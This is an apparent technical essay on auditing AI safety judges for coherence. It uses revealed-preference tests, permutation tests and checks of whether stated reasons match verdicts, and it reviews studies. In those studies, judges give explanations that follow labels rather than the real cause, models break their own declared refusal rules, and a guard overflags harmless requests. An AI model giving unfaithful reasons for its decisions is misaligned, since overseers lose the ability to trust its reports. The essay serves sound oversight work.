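Suppose an AI labeler compares five responses to one prompt. A is clearly the safest and E the most dangerous, and the labeler always ranks those two correctly, but it picks at random among B, C and D. Only three of the ten pairs are decided at random, so the labeler passes the pairwise test 75% of the time. A judge that flips a coin for every pair would pass 12% of the time.

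The auditor could now add five menus of three. If every menu includes A, the labeler picks A each time and still passes 75% of the time. With the four menus that leave A out, plus one that includes it, the labeler passes only 3% of the time. Bronars power is 99.95% for both sets of menus, so it does not help the auditor choose between them.

Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) point out in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that two budgets can reveal a contradiction only if they cross, and that the test is weak if they cross far from the bundles people choose. To allow for this, the researchers built artificial subjects by drawing one real subject's choice for each budget.

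The two methods gave different results for a pair of experiments, one on generosity and one on gambling. Bronars power was 75% for generosity and 91% for gambling. With artificial subjects built from real choices, power was 77% and 75%. The generosity experiment did relatively better by the second measure because its subjects tended to choose near the points where budgets crossed.

An auditor with several judges could build artificial judges by drawing the answer to each question from one of the real judges. But this can exaggerate the test's power, because a mixture of two coherent policies may contain contradictions that neither judge would produce. Andreoni and colleagues had the same problem because their subjects' tastes differed. When they drew choices mainly from people who had chosen similarly on the other budgets, power fell to 36% and 49% at one intermediate setting.

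### Reshuffling the judge's own verdicts

Many judges that give safe-or-unsafe verdicts rarely flag anything, which also makes a pass weaker evidence. On the medicine judge's twelve kinds of case, a judge that flips coins passes the factor test only 1.2% of the time. But a judge that ignores the answer and flags one case in 20 at random passes 57% of the time, mostly by flagging nothing.

A permutation test helps show how much a pass proves by comparing the judge's verdicts with shuffled versions of them. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) developed such a test for shoppers. It keeps the budgets fixed and shuffles the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods. If the shopper ignored prices, the real choices should look no more consistent than the shuffled ones.

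In one example, nine choices between two goods have a CCEI of 0.984, which looks nearly perfect. But 2.49% of the 362,880 ways to arrange those choices score at least as high, so the result is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Economists often use a fixed cutoff instead, such as 0.95, which Hal Varian suggested and admitted choosing mainly for sentimental reasons.

For the medicine judge, the auditor keeps the number of "unsafe" verdicts the same and shuffles which of the twelve kinds of case receive them.

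| Kinds of case flagged | Shuffles that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% |

A judge that flags only the most dangerous kind of case passes the test, but so does one in twelve shuffles of its verdicts. The auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating the test with other answers. If the judge flags only the most dangerous kind of case among the versions of three different answers, and the auditor shuffles the verdicts separately for each answer, only one combination of shuffles in 1,728 passes all three tests.

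A judge that flags nothing passes the test in every shuffle. It may well follow a coherent policy, but passing is no evidence that its verdicts depend on the case. Cherchye and colleagues similarly exclude shoppers who always buy goods in the same proportions. Such shoppers may have perfectly consistent preferences, but shuffling their choices changes nothing.

Shuffling can also expose a flaw in the auditor's design. If the auditor always shows responses in alphabetical order, a judge that always picks the first one will produce a perfectly consistent ranking of A, then B, then C. If the auditor records the picks as "first" or "second" and shuffles them, every shuffle will also pass, because all the picks are "first".

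### How close a passing judge came to failing

Andreoni and colleagues propose the Afriat power index for budget choices that satisfy GARP. It measures how much larger the budgets would have to be before a violation appeared.

In the earlier example, a judge has 100 minutes a day for reviews. On Monday a dose review takes two minutes and a self-harm review takes one, and on Tuesday these times are reversed. Suppose the judge now chooses 20 dose reviews and 60 self-harm reviews on Monday, then 60 dose reviews and 20 self-harm reviews on Tuesday. Each day's set of reviews would have taken 140 minutes on the other day, so the two choices could not have contradicted each other unless the daily budgets were at least 40% larger.

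Now suppose the judge chooses 32 dose reviews and 36 self-harm reviews on Monday, then 36 dose reviews and 32 self-harm reviews on Tuesday. Each bundle would have taken 104 minutes on the other day, so the same choices would produce a violation if the budgets were just over 4% larger. This pass is better evidence of coherence because the judge had more opportunity to fail. The narrow margin does not mean that the judge is nearly incoherent, since a judge with a policy of doing roughly equal numbers of both reviews would always choose bundles like these.

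Menus and safe-or-unsafe verdicts have no budget to enlarge, but the auditor can randomly change a few of the judge's answers and see how often the altered set fails the test. For budgets, Andreoni and colleagues similarly measure the smallest amount of noise that produces violations in at least 5% of the altered sets. If a judge's picks on all ten pairs of five actions form a ranking, changing each pick with a probability of about 0.9% is enough to reach that 5%. The test is therefore sensitive to scattered errors, but it can't detect a change to only the pick between two neighbors in the ranking, because the result is another ranking.

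### Small violations and clean records

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) argues that a pass is informative only if the data could have ruled out a departure from rationality large enough to matter. Its example is a shopper who makes ten purchases, each at different prices, without contradicting themselves. The shopper may still be irrational, just as a student may pass a ten-question test by guessing.

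Their theory relates the number of observations, the size of the departure, and the probability of detecting it, so choosing any two gives a bound on the third. It assumes that a small change in prices causes only a small change in purchases, within a known limit. The researchers present the theory as a foundation, not a ready-made procedure, partly because that limit is hard to know. The assumption is also doubtful for safety judges, since changing one word can reverse a verdict.

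An auditor who only wants to estimate how often violations occur doesn't need this assumption. If a share *r* of matched pairs contain a contradiction, the probability of finding at least one in *n* independent pairs is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding a contradiction, the auditor needs to test 59 pairs if 5% of pairs contain one, 299 if 1% do, and 2,995 if 0.1% do.

By the same formula, if the true violation rate is 1%, the auditor will still find no violations in 300 independent tests about 5% of the time. So if 300 tests find no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no violations, the auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests. If there were three violations in 300 tests, the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

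These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and tests that share a verdict are not independent. *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives a formula for the minimum power of tests such as GARP. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the formula uses only independent sets of comparisons, because a comparison of A with B is related to one of B with C.

The medicine judge's twelve kinds of case form 20 pairs that differ by one factor, so testing 15 answers gives an auditor 300 pairs. If none of those pairs contains a contradiction, the auditor has 15 clean answers, not 300 independent results. The share of all answers with at least one contradiction could still be as high as 18%.

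The limit also applies only to the kind of cases tested. If the auditor samples 300 answers from ordinary traffic and one in ten is borderline, about 30 will be borderline. Even if the test finds no violations among those 30, the violation rate on borderline answers could still be nearly 10%.

### Two studies of models choosing from budgets

Two older studies of economic and moral choices illustrate the difference between beating random choice and being coherent. Neither tested a safety judge.

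*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the GPT-3.5 experiment that Andrews describes. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices, and its average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every kind of choice. The test had high power against random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

The test's power did not guarantee that the model would be consistent in other formats. The average CCEI fell to between 0.70 and 0.90 when the same prices were given as points per unit instead of units per point, and was between 0.78 and 0.91 when the model had to choose from 11 options on the budget line.

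A model could also have passed the original test by ignoring prices and always putting 50 points on each good. Its CCEI would be exactly 1, because a shopper who maximizes the product of the two quantities makes the same choices. It would also pass the researchers' check that the model bought less of a good when its relative price rose. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's preferences suggest that it responded to prices by putting extra points on the cheaper good.

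Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how strongly they agreed with five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. Each model answered freely once, then went through 160 rounds of choosing from 100 sets of answers. All the sets in a round satisfied one constraint, which forced trade-offs between the answers, as a budget does.

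Seror compared each model's CCEI with the CCEIs of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same options. Several models always picked "Option 1", and they correctly get no credit under this comparison because the options were drawn at random.

Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of their random sets. Chance alone would produce about two such models, and if the models were independent, it would produce seven or more only about 0.3% of the time. So some models probably made more consistent choices than chance would produce, but it is hard to say which, because the lowest p-value was 0.006 and a standard correction for testing 39 models would require about 0.001. Five models scored lower than at least 95% of their random sets.

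Seror says the seven models have approximately stable moral preferences. But their CCEIs were only 0.33 to 0.42, so any such preferences fit their choices loosely. Seror notes that the scores may understate consistency, because the 100 options in a round might not include the one a consistent model would pick. Beating random choice by this much would be far too low a standard for a safety judge.

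### When more options make the test weaker

Adding options makes a pairwise test harder to pass, because the auditor also adds comparisons. Adding goods to a budget test without adding budgets makes it easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that relative prices keep varying across goods and never become extreme.

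A loop of revealed preferences can form only if at least one chosen bundle leans heavily toward goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. This rarely happens when a random chooser spreads spending over many goods.

In simulations where prices varied about as much as in US grocery data, over 90% of sets of random choices from ten budgets satisfied GARP once there were nine goods. With 50 budgets and 20 goods, 95% did. An auditor who asks a judge only ten times to divide review time among nine kinds of answer will therefore learn almost nothing from a pass.

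More similar prices make the test harder to pass by chance, because the budgets cross more often. With 25 budgets, 90% of random choices passed when there were 14 goods. Halving the spread of prices raised the number of goods needed to reach that pass rate to 42.

Another remedy is to test a stricter hypothesis, in which the goods form groups and the chooser has consistent preferences within each group and overall. With 24 goods and ten budgets, 99.96% of random choices satisfied ordinary GARP, but at most 7% satisfied the stricter conditions when the goods were divided into six groups of four. For a judge, the groups might be medical, violent and financial content, but the auditor would need a reason to expect the judge to treat them separately.

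The factor test weakens in a similar way when the auditor compares unrelated answers. Suppose each yes-or-no factor is present in half the answers, independently of the others. The judge can contradict itself only on pairs that have an order, which make up 57% of random pairs with four factors, 11% with ten and 0.6% with 20. The auditor can avoid this problem by deliberately creating ordered pairs from matched versions of one answer.

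### Choosing cases, repeats and a smallest violation

An auditor should first decide which violation to look for and how common it must be to matter. For the medicine judge, the violation might be that adding a warning turns a "safe" verdict into "unsafe" on 2% of borderline answers. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such reversal requires 149 independent borderline answers, each in two versions. With five runs per version, that is 1,490 verdicts. If the auditor accepts an 80% chance, 80 answers and 800 verdicts are enough.

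The auditor can find borderline answers by looking for ones on which other judges disagree. Choosing answers on which the tested judge varies between runs would fill the sample with its noisiest cases. The auditor should also include a separate group of clear cases, because all of GPT-4o-mini's moderation failures in PrefGraph's benchmark occurred on clear cases. Sixty are enough for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of such cases.

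The number of times to run each test depends on how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. If a judge should flag both versions of an answer but misses each 5% of the time, using the majority verdict from five runs reduces false contradictions to about 0.1% of pairs. Across 149 pairs, the chance of at least one false contradiction is still about one in six, so the auditor should rerun any contradictory pair, perhaps 20 times, before counting it.

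Before testing the real judge, the auditor should try the whole test on simulated judges. One should follow a coherent policy, with verdicts that vary realistically between reruns, to show how often the test raises a false alarm. Another should follow the same policy but reverse the effect of a warning on 2% of borderline answers. If the test misses that fault too often, the auditor needs more cases or better-chosen ones.

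## Comparing the judge's stated reasons with its verdicts

Most safety judges return a reason with the verdict, which may be a sentence of explanation, a rule from the written policy, or a statement of how the judge weighed one concern against another. Developers rely on these reasons to correct false alarms or rewrite a policy, and users may see them when a filter blocks an answer. A judge can give reasons that don't match its verdicts even if it passes every test of the verdicts themselves.

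Suppose the medicine judge flags an answer and gives the missing warning as its reason. The reason entails the verdict if, together with the written policy, it requires flagging the answer. The missing warning caused the verdict if adding a warning would have changed it. If the judge also states a general rule, such as flagging every answer without a warning, an auditor can check whether that rule predicts the judge's verdicts on new answers.

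A judge can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a judge might react to the language of the conversation but always cite a missing warning. Its reasons may then entail its verdicts, even though adding a warning doesn't change them. In another case, a missing warning may have caused one verdict, but the declared rule predicts other verdicts poorly because the judge ignores warnings whenever the dose is normal.

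### Consistent verdicts with inconsistent reasons

The factor test uses the result model, which ignores the judge's reasons, while Horty's reason model takes them into account. As Liu and colleagues define the reason model, the factors the judge cites must outweigh all the opposing factors by themselves.

Suppose a nurse asks about a painkiller, and the chatbot's answer gives a dose over the limit and a warning. The judge passes the answer, citing only that the user is a nurse. Given the same answer without the warning, the judge flags it, citing the dose.

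| Answer to a nurse, over-limit dose | Verdict | Cited reason | Ranking implied by the verdict | Ranking implied by the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | safe | nurse | {warning, nurse} over {over-limit dose} | {nurse} over {over-limit dose} |
| Without a warning | unsafe | over-limit dose | {over-limit dose} over {nurse} | {over-limit dose} over {nurse} |

The verdicts alone are consistent, because the warning could account for the difference between them. They are inconsistent when combined with the judge's stated reasons, which give being a nurse more weight than an over-limit dose in one case and less in the other.

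In general, let *R* be the cited reason and *A* the set of all opposing factors in the case. The verdict then ranks a set *V* above a set *U* whenever *R* ⊆ *V* and *U* ⊆ *A*. Two verdicts contradict each other if they rank some pair of sets in opposite ways. Opposite verdicts on two cases are therefore contradictory exactly when each cited reason is also present in the other case. Here the verdicts are contradictory because the user is a nurse and the dose is over the limit in both cases. A short program can check this condition for every pair in a large set of verdicts.

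If the judge had cited the warning, alone or together with the user's occupation, there would be no contradiction, because the flagged answer has no warning. The fewer factors a judge cites for a verdict, the more that verdict commits it to in other cases. A judge that always cites every factor supporting its verdict is held only to the result model.

The reason model still lets a judge depart from an earlier decision if it cites something new. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives an example. An airline refuses to let a passenger bring a crocodile on board, and a court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is restrained by a leash or cage. Another passenger later brings a dog that poses the same kind of risk and is also restrained. The court can rule for this passenger on the ground that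 the dog is an assistance animal, but not on the ground that it is restrained, because the court has already decided that the risk outweighs restraint.

Courts sometimes also avoid a precedent by treating a fact that the earlier court never cited as if it had been necessary to the result. Mullins shows that if later courts may always do this, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and the wording of a court's reasons no longer constrains later decisions.

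Similarly, if an auditor points out the contradiction and asks for an explanation, the judge can reply that the warning mattered too. The auditor should therefore use the reasons the judge gave with its original verdicts. Mullins defends the reason model partly by treating reinterpretation as a constrained form of overruling a precedent, and an auditor could likewise record a revised reason as a change of policy.

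A judge asked for a one-line reason may name only the most important factor, as a person would. In that case, a contradiction between the reason and the judge's other verdicts shows that the explanation is incomplete, which may matter to its readers, but not that the judge changed its policy. To test the policy, the auditor should ask for every factor the verdict depends on.

### Checking that the reason supports the verdict

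For an entailment check, the auditor first removes any words that announce the verdict, such as "this answer is unsafe", from the judge's reason. The auditor then gives the reason and the written policy to a reader, who may be a person or another model. The reader doesn't see the verdict, or the answer, because they might judge the answer for themselves and ignore the reason. The reader chooses "safe", "unsafe" or "not settled", and the auditor compares this choice with the actual verdict.

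A separate check compares the judge's stated reason with the answer to see whether the reason is true. If the judge says that an answer has no warning when it has one, that reason doesn't justify the verdict, even if the verdict would follow from it.

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) study both problems in guardrail models. They score policy grounding (whether the reason applies the policy correctly to the text) and decision entailment (whether the verdict follows from the reason). They also distinguish two kinds of mismatch: under-enforcement, where the reason identifies a harmful risk but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the reason describes something permitted but the verdict is "unsafe". An auditor should count these separately, since under-enforcement lets harmful content through and over-enforcement blocks harmless content.

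To reduce both, they trained guardrail models on examples whose reasons and verdicts fit together, then trained them further to preserve a link between the parts of the network that produce each. In one comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model's average of the two scores for judging prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39, apparently on a ten-point scale. The first stage alone raised it to 9.11. Elsewhere, the paper reports 8.39 for the same model before this training, so part of the gain may come from how the scores were measured.

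An average of 9.4 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that most reasons have a small fault, or that 94% are perfect and 6% contradict the verdict completely. The share of contradictory outputs would be more useful to an auditor. The most consistent model, a version trained with DPO (a common method that uses pairs of better and worse outputs), made slightly worse decisions than ConsisGuard. It scored 9.65 for consistency against ConsisGuard's 9.36, but its average F1 was 80.7% against 81.6%.

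Another weakness of the training data is that a teacher model saw the correct verdict before writing each reason. The guardrail models therefore learned from justifications for decisions someone else had already made. This training can make a model's reasons match its verdicts, but the match doesn't show that either produced the other.

### Changing cited and uncited factors

To find out what a verdict depends on, the auditor has to change the case. A result by Liu and colleagues suggests removing the supporting factors that the judge did not cite. They prove that a set of verdicts with reasons is consistent exactly when some two-way monotonic classifier gives the judge's verdicts on these stripped-down cases. Each reason therefore commits the judge to the same verdict on the stripped-down case. When the judge passed the nurse's answer and cited only the nurse, it was committed to passing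 the version without a warning. It flagged that version, so the contradiction in the example is also a failed causal check.

The full check uses four versions of each case: the original, one without the cited factors, one without the uncited factors that support the verdict, and one without either. Everything else stays the same, including the factors against the verdict.

| Without the cited factors | Without the uncited factors | What the verdict depends on |
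|---|---|---|
| verdict changes | verdict stays | the cited factors |
| verdict stays | verdict changes | the uncited factors |
| verdict changes | verdict changes | both together |
| verdict stays | verdict stays | either alone, or neither |

The version with both sets of factors removed distinguishes between the two possible explanations for the last row. If the verdict changes only in that version, each set was enough by itself to produce the original verdict. If the verdict still doesn't change, the judge is responding to something else, and the auditor can try features outside the factor list, such as the language of the conversation or an apology at the start.

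Here too, the auditor should compare how often the judge flags each version over repeated runs. Suppose that in 19 of 20 runs the judge flags an answer that gives a 15-year-old user a dose above the limit, and it cites the dose as its reason. It still flags the answer in 18 of 20 runs when the dose is normal, but in only 3 of 20 when the user is an adult. The verdict then depends mainly on the user's age rather than the dose the judge cites.

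### When more than one reason is enough

The simplest version of this check removes only the factor the judge cited, and a true and sufficient reason can fail it. For example, a policy might forbid both over-limit doses and any dosing advice to minors. If the judge rejects an answer to a 15-year-old because the dose is over the limit, correcting the dose should not change the verdict, since the answer still gives dosing advice to a minor. An auditor who relied on this check alone would wrongly conclude that the dose had played no part.

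*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how common this can be. It covers seven rule systems for software access, software deployment and US benefits, all of which give exact decisions. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of requests that the rules had denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either was enough to disqualify it, but Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again.

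In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the denials with two or more independent reasons still stood after any single reason was corrected. The models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, not their own verdicts, but a written safety policy with several prohibitions can have the same structure.

The study also warns against asking another model whether the reasons are correct. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of a sample of explanations highly for correctness. Those ratings barely separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An auditor who can edit the case and rerun the safety judge can check this directly,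 without another model's opinion.

Asking for every applicable rule raised the share of explanations that could lead to approval by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The same instruction should help a safety judge give reasons complete enough to test, though longer lists also tended to include more facts that did not affect the decision.

### Explanations that follow a label

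Another way to test what causes a verdict is to change information that should not affect it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare document summaries, so their evidence concerns writing quality, not safety. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The researchers kept the texts fixed and hid, showed or swapped the labels that supposedly identified their source, or replaced the labels with an uninformative badge.

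Some explanations followed the labels even when the verdict did not change. With Mistral-7B, about 43% of the explanations for unchanged verdicts were closer in wording to a description of the type of source that the label favored. The figure was 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most about 10% for the other three judges. In these cases the judges apparently adjusted the justification to the label but kept the decision, so an auditor who looked only at verdicts would see no effect.

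Tapwal and colleagues also report a much larger change in the explanations' overall content, of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, a value above 0.5 means that the numerical representations of two explanations point in opposing directions. That would be odd for two accounts of the same choice, so the reported values are hard to accept.

In another experiment, the judge gave a verdict with swapped labels and was then given the correct ones. With an ordinary prompt, it changed its verdict 76% to 85% of the time. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judge had to write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. This procedure also led judges to declare far more ties between near-identical summaries, so some of the stability may come from judges that returned a tie both times.

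Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not have the same benefit. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges given these criteria shifted further toward it than judges given none. Their explanations also matched the padding more often (48% to 70%, versus 30% to 55%). The criteria may just let the judge describe a preference for length in more respectable terms. The study reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little.

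An auditor could show a safety judge the same answer twice, labeled once as coming from a "safety-tested model" and once from an "uncensored model", and compare the verdicts and reasons. If the judge calls the same sentence careful under one label and reckless under the other, its reasons are unreliable even if its verdicts stay the same.

### Scoring a declared rule on new cases

The auditor can also ask the judge to state a rule that covers many cases, rather than a reason for one verdict, and score that rule like any other prediction. The auditor asks for the rule in a fresh session, with the same role and written policy as in deployment. A vague rule is hard to score, so the auditor might ask the medicine judge which of the twelve kinds of case it would flag. The judge should answer before it sees any of the test answers.

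The auditor then collects verdicts on real answers and uses half of them to fit a rule. For this judge, a program can try all 50 patterns consistent with the expected directions and keep the one that matches the most verdicts. The auditor tests how well each rule predicts the other half.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 400 held-out answers. A rule that always says "safe" matches 320 verdicts, the declared rule matches 336, and the fitted rule matches 372. The fitted rule therefore gains 52 correct predictions over "always safe", while the declared rule gains 16, or 31% as many. So the judge follows a simple rule fairly closely, but not the one it declared. If the fitted rule had also matched only 336, the declared rule would describe the verdicts as well as any rule based on these four facts, and the remaining mismatches would come from other features or random variation.

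The comparison should also include the rule in the written policy, because a judge asked for its rule may repeat its prompt. The check then measures whether the judge follows the written policy, not whether it can describe its own behavior. The auditor should write extra answers on which two of the rules disagree, since these are the most informative.

The same idea applies to trade-offs. Yamin and colleagues found that self-reported error costs explained far fewer medical decisions than fitted costs did.

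The largest published test of models' declared safety rules covers how the models themselves respond to requests, not how they judge others' responses. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models five questions about their policy on each of 45 kinds of harmful request. Mittal sorted the replies into absolute refusals, rules with stated exceptions, rules that also depend on how the request is framed, and replies too vague to test. Mittal then compared the rules with the models' responses to benchmark prompts, across 47,496 observations.

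| Model | Absolute rules | No testable rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0.294 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0.245 |

DeepSeek's stated rule, for example, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Its consistency in that category was zero. For every model, most violations were answers to requests covered by a stated rule of always refusing. o4-mini followed its stated rules most consistently, but it gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories. Multiplying its consistency score by the share of categories with a testable rule lowers the score to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's.

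The scores are weaker evidence about the declared rules than they seem. All the violations came from one benchmark of harmful prompts, and Mittal's method predicts a refusal on all of those prompts whether the rule is absolute or has exceptions. A model that refused them all would score perfectly there whatever rules it had declared. The declared rules might therefore predict no better than "always refuse", so an audit needs that kind of baseline. Mittal also acknowledges that the five questions may have pushed models toward firmer commitments than they would otherwise make.

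### Recovering the rule from the verdicts

When the judge states no rule, or states one that predicts its verdicts poorly, the auditor may want a readable description of how the judge decides. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues built GloVE to produce such descriptions and tested it on two safety judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard (*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, 2025).

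GloVE first explains individual verdicts. A separate language model suggests concepts that might support or oppose each verdict, and a tool called LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge. GloVE keeps only the concepts that those words support. In one example, it explained that a judge had wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful because of the cutting and distressing imagery, despite the cooking context. GloVE then groups similar concepts across many verdicts and merges them into general rules in the same "because" and "despite" form.

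The rules matched 71% to 98% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, depending on the dataset, and 57% to 97% of Llama Guard's. The highest figures came from datasets of mostly or entirely harmful requests, where labeling every request harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 60% of Llama Guard's.

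The rules can also stop describing the judge when the cases change. On one dataset, adding unrelated text before and after each case lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by four. Gajcin and colleagues present this as a sign that the rules are robust, but it is a problem for an auditor. If the judge and the rules were about equally accurate on these cases before the text was added, as they were on the full dataset, they must have disagreed on roughly a third of them afterward.

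People also found the rules hard to use. Eighteen employees of the researchers' organization each tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts from XSTest. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older word-based method. The difference was not significant. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped.

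The declared rule for an AI labeler that compares two responses may be a set of priorities, such as preventing harm before being helpful. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, infer such priorities from two datasets of safety preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair, if either, better followed each of 21 principles. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. They counted how often the labeler's choice agreed with each principle when it conflicted with another. They then gave each principle a weight, so that the difference between two weights predicts which principle the labeler will follow, using the same logistic formula as reward models.

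No principle always took priority in the human labels. On HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful ranked near the bottom. Two reward models trained on these labels ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the humans. DeepSeek-V3, asked directly which response it preferred, ranked 53% of pairs differently on HH-RLHF but 16% on PKU-SafeRLHF. An auditor can compare a labeler's declared priorities with those inferred from its labels in the same way.

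Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs where at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other. The human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of such pairs on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call this arbitrariness, but nobody had told the labelers to follow these 21 principles, and they may have had reasons not on the list. GPT-4o's rate was below 1%, which is expected because GPT-4o also decided what each principle favors. An audit needs people or a different model to make that decision.

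Fitting one weight per principle hides any cycle in the priorities, just as a reward model's scores do, so the auditor should check the pairwise counts for cycles before fitting the weights.

### How the question changes the size of the gap

A judge may seem to violate its stated priorities because the auditor forced it to state priorities it didn't have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 language models and 16 values, using moral dilemmas instead of safety verdicts. Each model gave its stated preferences by comparing values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and showed its revealed preferences by choosing between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by each method and measured how well the two rankings correlated.

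When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose for many of them, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Leaving out these neutral answers removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. But when the models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few definite choices remained.

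A single figure for the gap between a judge's stated priorities and its verdicts is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the answer options and the share of neutral replies. When collecting verdicts, the auditor should offer the same options the judge has in deployment. When asking about priorities, the auditor should allow "depends" and then ask what it depends on, since the reply may contain a testable rule. If the judge replies "depends" to everything, it has declared no priorities, and the auditor should report that instead of a correlation based on a handful of comparisons.

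Putting a judge's declared priorities into its prompt does not reliably make its verdicts follow them. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models tested. A developer who adds a judge's declared rule to its prompt should therefore repeat the predictive check.

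### Justifying a verdict without describing its cause

A defender of the AI judge could object that its stated reasons are not meant to report what caused the verdict. Nobody expects a court's published opinion to describe what went on in the judge's mind. The judge may have begun with a hunch and looked for arguments afterward, but the opinion is still useful because it shows that the law supports the outcome and gives later courts guidance to follow. On this view, a safety judge that fails the causal check has not necessarily done anything wrong.

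The objection is sound for some uses. If a developer only needs a record showing that each blocked answer broke a rule, a true reason that entails the verdict is enough, even if the judge would have blocked the answer without it. But if a user adds a warning because the judge cited its absence, and the judge blocks the revised answer too, the user needed to know what the verdict depended on. A developer who reads the reasons to find out whether a judge is treating some users unfairly also needs to know this.

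The objection also does not excuse a judge that fails the other checks. A justification is supposed to hold for similar cases, so a judge whose reasons justify its verdicts should be held to those reasons later, as the reason model requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi answer unsafe, citing its lack of warnings. That reason could justify the verdict considered alone, but it applied equally to the English original, which the judge passed.

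## What a failed test shows about the judge

Suppose that in all 20 reruns, the medicine judge passes an answer with an over-limit dose and a warning when an ordinary adult asks, but flags the same answer when a nurse asks. This can't happen if the judge follows one policy and being a nurse can only count toward a safe verdict. At least one of those two hypotheses is false, but the verdicts alone don't show which.

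Every consistency test has this limitation because it checks coherence together with assumptions about the policy, the relevant facts or the options. The table lists the main explanations for a failure that persists across reruns, with a further test for each.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy is ambiguous | Write out each reading as a separate policy and rerun the cases | The contradictions disappear under every version |
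| The judge uses several policies in turn | Split the verdicts by the suspected trigger, such as language | Each group is consistent on fresh cases |
| The auditor left out a relevant factor | Vary only that factor in new matched cases | The verdicts follow it |
| The judge's priorities are incomplete | Slightly improve one of two options | The improvement doesn't settle the choice |
| The standard properly depends on the menu | State the norm and predict choices from new menus | One ranking explains the choices the norm permits |
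| The judge has no stable policy | Predict verdicts on fresh cases | No rule does better than the most common verdict |

Several explanations may be true of the same judge, so the auditor should report how many contradictions each one removes. Trying many explanations also makes it more likely that one will seem to work by chance. If the first five each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The auditor should therefore confirm any explanation on new cases.

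### Whether choices alone can be inconsistent

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". In Sen's view, nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Sen's example of a guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, but they make sense once we know that the guest wants both to eat good fruit and to be polite.

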